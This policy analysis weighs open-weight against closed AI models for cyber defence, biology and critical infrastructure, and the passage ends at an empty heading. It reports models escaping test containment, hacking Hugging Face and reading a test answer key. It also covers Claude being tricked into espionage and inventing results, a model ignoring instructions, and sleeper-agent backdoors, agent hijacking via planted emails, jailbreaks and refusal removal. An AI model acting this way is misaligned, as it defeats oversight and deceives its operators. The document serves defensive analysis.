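AISI and CAISI could resolve much of the disagreement by running the same tests on every leading model, including American open models such as Ergo and Beam. Private software would be better for these tests than well-known open-source programs, which models may have memorised. The institutes could also test closed models twice, once with safeguards off and once as ordinary customers get them, to show how much of the measured advantage is available to a utility paying for access.

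If no open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on Epoch's index by April 2027, the lag will have exceeded a year and the narrowing of 2026 will look temporary. If several have surpassed it by then, the lead that closed models gained in April 2026 will have been brief.

A grid operator could not tell from either result whether it needs the better model. To find out, a national cyber agency could have an open-weight model and the best available closed model search the same control software, then count the serious flaws that only the closed model finds. If there are hardly any, the open-weight model is good enough even for this work, but if there are dozens, the operator has a strong reason to keep paying for the closed model for as long as it has access.

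## Do released weights help attackers more than defenders?

As open-weight models catch up with closed ones, they become more useful both to a power company that needs a fallback and to its attackers. Publicly reported cyber attacks have used both open and closed models, often against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. Releasing weights seems to do little extra harm to a well-staffed bank, but may do real harm to a small utility that can't use the same models to defend itself. Biological attacks need separate treatment because they could do far more damage and defending against them would take much longer.

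### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow, including older open-weight models, ordinary hacking software, and closed models that an attacker rents under a false name. If a thief uses a newly released model to hack a bank but could have done it just as easily with a rented closed model, the release added no harm.

The benefits of releasing weights also have to be judged against what people could do without the release. A bank that repairs a flaw with a downloaded model gains from the release only if no rented model would have worked as well.

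The test is hard to apply because attacks with downloaded weights leave fewer traces. The developer of a closed model can discover misuse and publicly report it, but nobody else sees what an attacker does with a private copy unless investigators obtain the attacker's files. The shortage of confirmed attacks with private copies is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

There are some signs that attackers run models privately. The South Korean security company Genians found several indications that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used and experimented with locally run models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025 and was designed for attacks and to run on private servers. Neither example shows that private use caused additional harm to victims.

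### Removing safeguards, and making them last

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at "a few thousand dollars in compute", which a criminal gang can afford. Some attackers may not even need to remove safeguards, since Kimi K3's did not stop the model from attempting attacks in the British and American tests.

Attackers can remove a model's safeguards because developers usually add them late in training. The model first learns from a large body of text, some of it dangerous, and is then trained to refuse certain requests. This later training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place.

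Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with disappointing results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined defences that had looked durable and found that modest changes to the test could make them fail. A developer that reports a tamper-resistant safeguard may not have tested it against the attacks that would break it.

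Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better than adding safeguards after training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data from which the researchers had filtered text related to biological threats. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks.

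The same researchers reported that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This seriously limits the method. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed.

Filtering training data suits biology much better than hacking. A model that reviews code for a power company needs to know what flaws look like and how attackers use them, so removing that knowledge would make it useless for defence, whereas very few of the company's employees will ask it about biological viruses. But only the developer can filter the data, because it has to happen before training, so a ministry can't do it to a model it has downloaded. Filtering the data for future models also doesn't change the weights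 that people already have.

To address the risk of hacking, De Gregorio suggests a compromise in which developers publish a model's core weights but license the most sensitive components to approved users, while acknowledging that this would be technically difficult.

### The South Korean breaches

The best-known criminal case involving open-weight models came to light in South Korea on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) gave an early count of at least seven financial institutions and 68,000 people affected. Shinhan Bank alone reported that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked. By 14 October the Financial Services Commission, the national regulator, had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial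 firms, expose 100,000 records*).

The regulator's count kept rising, reaching 40 incidents at 37 firms and about 473,000 leaked records by 3 November (Do, 2026, *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*). Thieves had also taken about 1 billion won, less than $1 million, from some small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment companies and online lenders. The regulator had found no leaked account passwords and no losses by individual customers.

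Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese program for penetration testing, which means mock attacks that the target has authorised. ARTEX uses a language model to decide what to do. It can automate both finding weaknesses and planning an attack that exploits them (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*).

The American security company CrowdStrike found infrastructure connected to the campaign and published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker mainly ran ARTEX on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which develops GLM, publish weights, while xAI sells Grok as a closed model.

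AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) names Claude Code as one of the suspect's tools. This is accurate but easy to misread, because Claude Code can run other developers' models, and at least some of the attacker's sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok.

Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) relays CrowdStrike's assessment that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of access to models. If so, the attacker rented access and didn't need the weights. Publishing the weights may still have helped the attacker indirectly, because anyone can host published weights and sell access without checking who the customers are. But a reseller can also pass requests on to a developer's own paid service, so using one doesn't show that publication mattered.

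The victims' defences were often poor. *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* (Do, 2026) reports that the regulator checked 555 financial firms against 12 requirements and found 130 firms deficient. Common failings were missing security patches, systems their makers no longer supported, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, so the attackers might have got in with a weaker model too.

The two House committees call the attacks in South Korea "an early warning" about Chinese open-weight models. The attacks are a fair warning about cheap automated hacking, but they are much weaker evidence against releasing weights, because the attacker apparently rented the main model, also had a closed one available, and faced many firms with basic weaknesses.

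The models probably helped mainly by saving labour, because an attacker with an automated tool can try many firms in a short time. The attacker may already have had specialised skills, so this case may not illustrate President Lee Jae Myung's statement that AI now lets people hack easily without them. CrowdStrike found a session in which the attacker asked for help with the CV of a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, who would presumably have such skills. According to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026), CrowdStrike could not confirm that this person was the attacker. In mid-October the regulator was still investigating whether one attacker was behind all the incidents and whether that attacker had used AI.

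South Korean rules have made defence harder by requiring financial firms to separate their internal networks from the internet, which limits their use of outside AI services. Regulators have discussed easing this requirement since June, and by November they were setting up a task force on removing it. An open-weight model could in principle run inside the separated network, so this is one case where holding the weights would give a defender an option that renting access to a model would not.

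### An espionage campaign on a closed model

A year earlier, attackers had run a large campaign using a closed model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was spying on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government with Claude. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise it well.

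The group used Anthropic's commercial coding agent. It falsely told the model that the work was defensive security testing, and built software to assign it tasks. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including searching for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. People intervened at only a few points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

Closed weights and safeguards did not keep a capable attacker from using the model, but they let Anthropic see the campaign, investigate it and warn others. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the victims might have noticed signs of an attack, but no developer could have told them that the same group was attacking thirty organisations.

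The open-weight models of the time would also have done the job less well, because they trailed closed ones by six to ten months in cyber work. Even Claude exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check them by hand. A weaker model would probably have needed more checking. Open weights added little risk from this kind of attacker in 2025 because a better closed model was available for rent. The added risk grows as closed developers get better at catching such groups.

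Espionage groups have since used open-weight models too. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 2026) described attacks on several high-value targets that used ARTEX and two models, DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike uses the name "Panda" for groups it links to China. The group's use of two models suggests that, like the attacker in South Korea, it did not depend on any one developer's decision to publish.

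### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, closed models from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and an open-weight model helped the defenders. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with their safeguards intentionally reduced, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Once inside Hugging Face, they read the answer key to the test they were taking.

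Hugging Face published its own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew where the attack had come from. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, had flagged the intrusion. The security team then had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through their developers' paid services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

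The team instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face did not say which models had refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has a commercial interest in this story, but its conclusion is restrained. It advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

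Open weights contributed nothing to this attack and saved the defenders a good deal of time. A closed supplier could have reduced that advantage by approving Hugging Face's team in advance. The two-day target for Anthropic's new Defense Access tier is fine for a company that applies before an attack, but too slow for one that applies during it.

GLM-5.2 was useful to the team because it did not refuse, and an attacker would value it for the same reason. A supplier that could tell defenders from attackers would be better for everyone except attackers, but in July the safeguards on the hosted models could not make that distinction.

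Limits on publishing weights would not have prevented the intrusion, because the models that carried it out had unpublished weights. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the intrusion mainly as a containment failure. They object to news coverage that said the models had gone rogue, because OpenAI's staff had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

### Military use by rivals

The standard example of a rival army benefiting from American weights is ChatBIT, which Reuters (2024) reported on in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*. Researchers from institutions that included the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military questions and intelligence work, despite Meta's ban on military use.

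The case shows very little marginal risk. The Llama model was small and already old, Chinese companies were publishing their own models, and a research paper about a chatbot is far from a system that troops use.

The Chinese army now needs American weights even less. Reuters (2025), in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, reported that Chinese military procurement notices referred to DeepSeek. The House committees' report has an annex on the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force and Z.ai, which is on the US Commerce Department's list of foreign companies subject to trade restrictions. If a Chinese developer works directly with the army, the army can get the model whether or not the developer publishes it.

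Published weights matter more to hostile countries that have no leading AI developer. North Korea, for example, can't easily buy a subscription from OpenAI, but it can download GLM-5.3. It would then have some of the same things the Pentagon wants, including a model that runs on a sealed network and that no foreign company can switch off. American limits on release would affect North Korea only if they kept developers from publishing a model clearly better than the Chinese ones it can already download.

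### Biology

Amodei worries that equal access to a model would favour the attacker in biology because defence is slow. A new vaccine needs design, trials, factories and people to administer it, and infections continue in the meantime.

The argument assumes that a model can help an attacker with the hard part, which in biology is the laboratory work. A pathogen can't be copied like software, and producing one depends on practical skill that is difficult to learn from text. Models do well on written biology tests, but those tests don't measure whether a person can carry out the work.

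*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than any written test, and it should lower estimates of how much those models could have helped an untrained person.

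A trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect, so the result does not show that the models gave no help. With two equal groups, if half of the people without AI succeeded, about 72 percent of those with AI would have had to succeed for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might get more out of a model's advice.

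Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that its stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A developer may treat a model as dangerous out of caution, so this does not prove that a novice with Opus 5.5 would succeed where the novices of 2025 failed.

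Open-weight models are now probably also stronger than the ones the novices used in the trial. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable in general as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released months after mid-2025, and anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but the trial is no longer grounds for reassurance about the weights available today.

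If closed models can reliably block dangerous biology requests, releasing an open model of equal ability also adds more marginal risk in biology than in hacking. A hacker who can't get good open weights can often deceive a closed model, because an attack on a network looks much like a test of its defences. In biology, a closed developer can block the most dangerous subjects for nearly everyone, since few customers have a legitimate need for them.

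The case for limits before release is therefore stronger in biology than in cyber security, even though the evidence of present harm is weaker. Such limits would also do little harm to defence and infrastructure. A grid operator loses nothing if its fallback model lacks virology knowledge, and the few military laboratories that need that knowledge could get restricted access to a version that includes it.

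### Large defenders and small utilities

The same release can help one organisation and harm another. Suppose that a large bank and a small waterworks each face 100 serious attempts at a break-in every year, and that 5 percent succeed. A new open-weight model then makes attacks cheaper, and the number of attempts doubles. The bank uses the model to find and repair its flaws, but the waterworks has nobody to run it. These figures are invented:

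| | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either organisation, before the release | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Bank, after the release | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Waterworks, after the release | 200 | 5% | 10 |

The bank is slightly safer and the waterworks has twice as many break-ins. Whether the country gains overall depends on how many organisations resemble each of them. If attackers would have doubled their attempts anyway using rented models, the release did not cause the extra break-ins at the waterworks.

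Attacks are getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government test from March 2026 in which a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. At that price, attackers have little reason to ignore small targets. The best public models completed more than half of the attack, while those available 18 months earlier had made almost no progress.

Defenders gain from AI too, if they have the staff and money to use it. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers knew of the flaw at the time, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. IBM found that organisations that used AI extensively in security saved an average of over $2 million per breach, though AI probably doesn't account for all of the saving, because those organisations are likely to be better run in other ways. Neither the SQLite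 discovery nor the savings IBM found depend on published weights.

Woodward and Rogoyski use the term "trailing edge" for organisations with old systems and few resources, which face stronger attackers but can't absorb the new defences. The South Korean figures fit this description quite well. The regulator found more weaknesses among payment companies and online lenders than elsewhere, and the stolen money came from small firms. However, larger firms were not always safe, and Shinhan's customers were also affected.

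Utilities can need much longer than a few days to fix a software flaw. A bank can usually install a repair overnight, but a waterworks may have to wait for a planned shutdown to change the software that runs its pumps, and some of its equipment may be too old to repair. If someone uses a released model to find a flaw in a common pump controller, attackers may be able to exploit the flaw for years.

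An operator with no one to run a model does not benefit from the release of better weights, and it is still exposed to attackers with rented models if the weights are withheld. It needs other people to handle its defence. South Korea's regulator plans a shared system that large financial firms will use to send the attack methods, addresses and malicious code they detect to the rest of the sector. A trial is due in December, and all firms are due to get access in early 2027. The regulator has also considered shared monitoring for small and medium-sized firms. A national cyber agency could do the same for waterworks, using whichever model is best.

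### Evidence that would settle the question

The regulator in the South Korean case could still measure marginal risk directly. It could rebuild copies of the breached systems and have authorised testers attack them under the same conditions with DeepSeek, with an older open-weight model, with a closed model as customers get it, and with ordinary tools. If the older model or the ordinary tools succeed nearly as often, DeepSeek's weights added little. Investigators could also establish whether the attacker ever held a copy of the weights, which would help show whether limiting publication would have made any difference.

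Insurers could measure the wider effect by comparing claims for break-ins before and after major open-weight releases, separately for large and small organisations. They could start with GLM-5.3, released at the end of August 2026, but one release isn't enough because closed models and new attack tools appear at around the same time. If claims from small organisations repeatedly rose after open releases but not after closed ones, that would be good evidence of harm.

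For biology, researchers could repeat the novice trial with current models, more participants and harmless materials. One group would work without AI, one with a closed model as sold to the public, and one with an open-weight model whose refusals the researchers had removed. The difference between the last two groups would be the closest available measure of how much publishing the weights helps novices. Governments would have to run such a trial under tight security and might reasonably keep some results secret, but could publish whether the difference was large.

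## Can a foreign open-weight model be trusted in critical systems?

A European grid operator that falls back on Kimi K3 after losing its American supplier will do its security work with a model made in Beijing. Its engineers could have four worries: the model might send their data to China, outsiders might manipulate it easily, it might give slanted answers or do worse work on some subjects, and its developer might have trained it to misbehave under conditions that nobody else knows.

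Running a foreign model on domestic servers removes most of the risk to data. Testers have found that some Chinese models are easy to manipulate and that some show political slant. There is no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese developer planting a hidden behaviour in a released model, but current tests could not rule out such a behaviour.

### Data sent to the developer

In 2025 the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. According to Calcalistech, the committee found that DeepSeek routed users' data through China Mobile, a state-controlled telecoms company. Both findings concern a service that DeepSeek runs. A downloaded model is a file of numbers with no connection of its own, and an operator can run it on an air-gapped network to ensure that it has no link to outside systems.

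American companies mostly seem to understand the difference between using a Chinese model and sending data to its developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports a congressional finding that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Those conversations are not sent to Alibaba under this arrangement.

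Data can still leak through the software around a model. Some older file formats for weights can contain runnable code, so engineers should accept only formats that contain only numbers. A model that can browse the web or send email can also leak data if someone manipulates it. The same precautions apply to American models.

### Manipulation by outsiders

A model that works as an agent reads emails, web pages and other material from strangers, and some of it may contain instructions meant to take over the model. CAISI calls this agent hijacking. For example, an email to a water company might include a line telling the model to forward the operators' passwords.

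CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

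A newer Chinese model did much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation. None of these attacks took over GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to write attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the American closed models.

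The risk of hijacking therefore justifies testing each model, but it is a weak reason to reject all Chinese ones. The tailored attacks also can't show how much of the remaining difference is due to a model's nationality rather than its openness. An attacker can download any open-weight model, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and practise on a private copy for weeks without anyone noticing.

Jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse, is a different problem. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, got past that model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They used simple methods that failed on Claude. The White House science chief,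 Michael Kratsios, blames distillation, which he says lets developers deliberately strip security protections from the resulting models (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)).

These figures matter for crime, but much less for a grid operator whose only users are its own engineers. A bank that lets customers use the model faces more risk.

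Operators should probably worry more about models that ignore instructions. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 did so repeatedly during testing, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A model with access to firewall settings can do a lot of damage by ignoring instructions, even if no enemy is involved.

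### Slanted answers and worse code

Chinese developers have to follow Chinese censorship rules, and this affects their models' answers. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The slant depends heavily on language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A power company using the model in Spanish would therefore see little slant, while an intelligence analyst questioning it in Chinese about Chinese documents would see the most. The analyst's work is also the most sensitive to slant.

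Political training may affect technical work too. In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 produced code with serious security flaws in 19 percent of cases when the request contained no politically sensitive words. When the request described an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27 percent. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so the effect came from the model and not from DeepSeek's online service.

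This is the most troubling finding for infrastructure, but it isn't evidence of sabotage. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the insecure code might be a side effect of training it to follow the party line. The study tested a model released in January 2025, and later Chinese models may behave differently. A power company in Taiwan should have the test repeated on any model it plans to use. It can also leave names and places out of its coding requests, but it has to check the code even then, because the baseline rate of insecure code, 19 percent, is already far too high.

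### Behaviour planted in training

A developer could train a model to behave well until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or the name of a particular control system. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained the models not to misbehave on other prompts that had provoked the behaviour, some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

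Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find a trigger like that by chance. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, possible sequences. A tester who tried a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

Testers who hold a model's weights can also measure its internal activity. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers did this with models in which they had planted bad behaviour, and could tell almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. They made no effort to hide the behaviour from this kind of measurement, but a hostile developer could try to.

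In a more realistic exercise, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find that aim. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. This is good evidence that access helps, but a ministry that downloads K3 gets the weights without the training data, and the exercise doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

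Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of outside testing will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even examining the weights won't reveal it. Nobody has shown that the result about weights extends to large language models.

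Brookings rightly argues that open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can scrutinise them, but open weights can be verified only in part. An operator can check that it is running the same file that others tested, and that the file hasn't changed since, but it can't confirm that the file is free of planted behaviour.

A developer also has reasons not to plant anything. Published weights are permanent evidence, and a discovery five years later would ruin the developer's reputation abroad. With a hosted service, a developer could give one targeted customer bad answers for one afternoon and leave nothing for investigators to examine. And a planted behaviour is useless unless someone can get the trigger to the model and the model has the power to do harm. An operator can control both to a large extent, so the sensible precautions depend on the job:

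| Use in a power company or ministry | Main danger | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising maintenance manuals | Ordinary mistakes | Staff check important points against the manual |
| Sorting incoming emails and alerts | Hijacking by the text it reads | The model can't send messages or change settings |
| Writing control software | Insecure code, whether accidental or planted | Independent review of all code |
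| Briefing officials about China | Slant | A second model from another country, and human experts |
| Changing plant or firewall settings unattended | Hijacking, disobedience or a planted trigger | Staff approve every change |

Most of these precautions would be wise with an American model as well.

### The House committees' report

Concern about Chinese models in the United States led the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China to publish a joint report on 20 November 2026. Their inquiry opened in April and covered both the open-weight models released by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax and the services those companies operate themselves (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). The committees first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere,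 which makes the Cursor coding tool, and later extended the inquiry to the delivery company DoorDash.

Over seven months the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies. They also received classified briefings, consulted frontier AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. Some of the developers they consulted presumably compete with the Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings:

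- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- Companies adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
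- China distributes open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, with state money behind it, and has begun to charge for them.
- The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

Only the last finding bears directly on whether a model is safe to run. The research on planted triggers supports the point about evaluations, though that research applies to models from any country. The report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence. The committees' main public example of danger is GLM-5.3's ability to build cyber exploits, which threatens an attacker's victims more than it threatens a company that uses the model to summarise invoices.

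The case studies are fairly mild too. The committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive", and Bot Mutiny notes that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one.

The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's equipment and to DJI's drones, which operators of power grids, water systems and pipelines adopted before Washington restricted new foreign drones in December 2025. Both comparisons are right about how cheap technology spreads. The Huawei comparison is weaker on security, because network equipment carries live traffic and needs updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded model can keep working without its developer's permission or any contact with the developer. A subscription to Moonshot's online service is more like Huawei's equipment.

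The chairmen point out that replacing a model can take months, but this is not specific to Chinese models. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, an American model.

The committees are partly right about dependence. They report that new licences make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. Those licences affect the next model a company wants, but GLM-5.2 came out under the permissive MIT licence, and in practice Z.ai can't take back copies that people already have. A report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". A country whose engineers know only Chinese models would indeed find it hard to switch, much as a country whose engineers know only American cloud services does.

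### Disclosure and procurement

The committees make 12 recommendations. Smalley lists among them an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions.

An AI bill of materials is a list of the models inside a product. This is the best of the recommendations, since a water company that buys maintenance software can't test a model it doesn't know about. It makes sense regardless of who is right about China. If security researchers found a planted behaviour in Qwen, the company could check the list and know within minutes whether it was affected.

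A ban on Chinese models needs a definition of "Chinese", which is difficult to write. Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, has an architecture based largely on DeepSeek's, and some of its training data came from Kimi. The architecture is only a design and carries no hidden behaviour, but the training data might. A rule based only on the developer's location would allow Inkling without any check, while a rule covering every Chinese influence would also ban many of the American alternatives.

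### The September advisory

The chairmen cite a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued in September 2026. The advisory is about distillation, not about running Chinese models, and its three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that gets round bans on Chinese customers, and teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. They also name the models copied, saying, for example, that Moonshot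 took data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and from Fable to train K3. They add that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data acquired this way.

If the accusations are true, they are a good argument for penalties and better account checks, but they are little help in judging whether K3 is dangerous to the company running it. A model trained on Claude's answers might even be less slanted than one trained only on Chinese material.

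One recommendation could make Chinese models less reliable, though. The agencies want American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful. Some of those altered answers could end up in the training data of the next Kimi or GLM, and so affect the systems of American and European companies that download it. The agencies presumably want copied models to be worse, but this would also harm allies.

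### The case against a ban

Brookings wrote in August that people who call for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models cite threats to national security "with little to no supporting evidence". The advisory, the House report and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 have since added evidence, mostly about copying and the models' usefulness to attackers. There is still little evidence that the models harm the people who run them.

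Brookings also expects a ban to raise costs. It compares the models with Chinese electric cars, which American tariffs have effectively kept out, leaving American buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers won markets elsewhere. Dille reported that the Business Software Alliance's appeal to Congress in December also rested partly on cost. Cost is a good argument against a general ban but a less persuasive one against a narrow ban, since a country might reasonably pay more for the few systems that can cause a blackout.

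*Model Panic*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that openness is a choice about engineering and distribution and should not be treated as Chinese. R Street accepts that open models bring risks, including tampering and supply-chain weaknesses, but would address them through better testing, tracking of where models come from and voluntary federal guidelines. Much of this resembles what the House committees recommend, so the two sides are closer on disclosure than their language suggests, and they disagree mainly about whether to bar Chinese models.

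The strongest argument against a general ban is that a Chinese-run service poses risks that a model file on a domestic machine does not. Banning Chinese-run services from critical infrastructure would stop data going to China and prevent a Chinese company from changing a model without notice. Extending the ban to files on domestic machines would add protection only against hijacking, slant, bad code and planted triggers. Tests can measure the first three and identify models that pass. Only planted triggers might justify a ban based on nationality, and only where a single hidden failure could be catastrophic and no precaution could contain it.

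A narrow bar of that kind seems reasonable for the United States, which has other models to use.

### When American models are foreign too

For Brazil or Indonesia, every frontier model is foreign. Their governments have the same four worries about an American closed model, and in some ways are less able to address them because they can't examine its weights.

The US government's arguments support this suspicion. If the Pentagon fears that Anthropic, a company subject to American law, might tamper with a future version of Claude, an Indonesian government ministry has even more reason to fear this.

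The September advisory would add to its doubts. The warning signs the agencies list include new accounts that immediately use as much as they can and traffic on the scale of a large organisation. A foreign power company that moved all its work to an American model in an emergency might show both signs, and could get subtly altered answers without knowing it.

R Street points out that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't wait for Washington to sort out its access rules after the cutoff in June, and will use whatever is available. A state in that position should ask which producer state it is more likely to quarrel with, and over what, rather than assume that Chinese models are safe because American ones can be withdrawn. Taiwan has obvious reasons to avoid Chinese models in its grid. Brazil might sensibly keep one Chinese and one American open-weight model and compare their answers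 on important questions. The two are unlikely to share a planted trigger, although distillation could give them some of the same flaws.

Such states can test models themselves. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October (日本時事新聞), and it needed no permission because the weights were already public. Smaller states could share an institute. They would also need different tests from CAISI's, which measure agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, because a Brazilian ministry, for example, would want to check for American bias too.

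### What a fully open public model would fix

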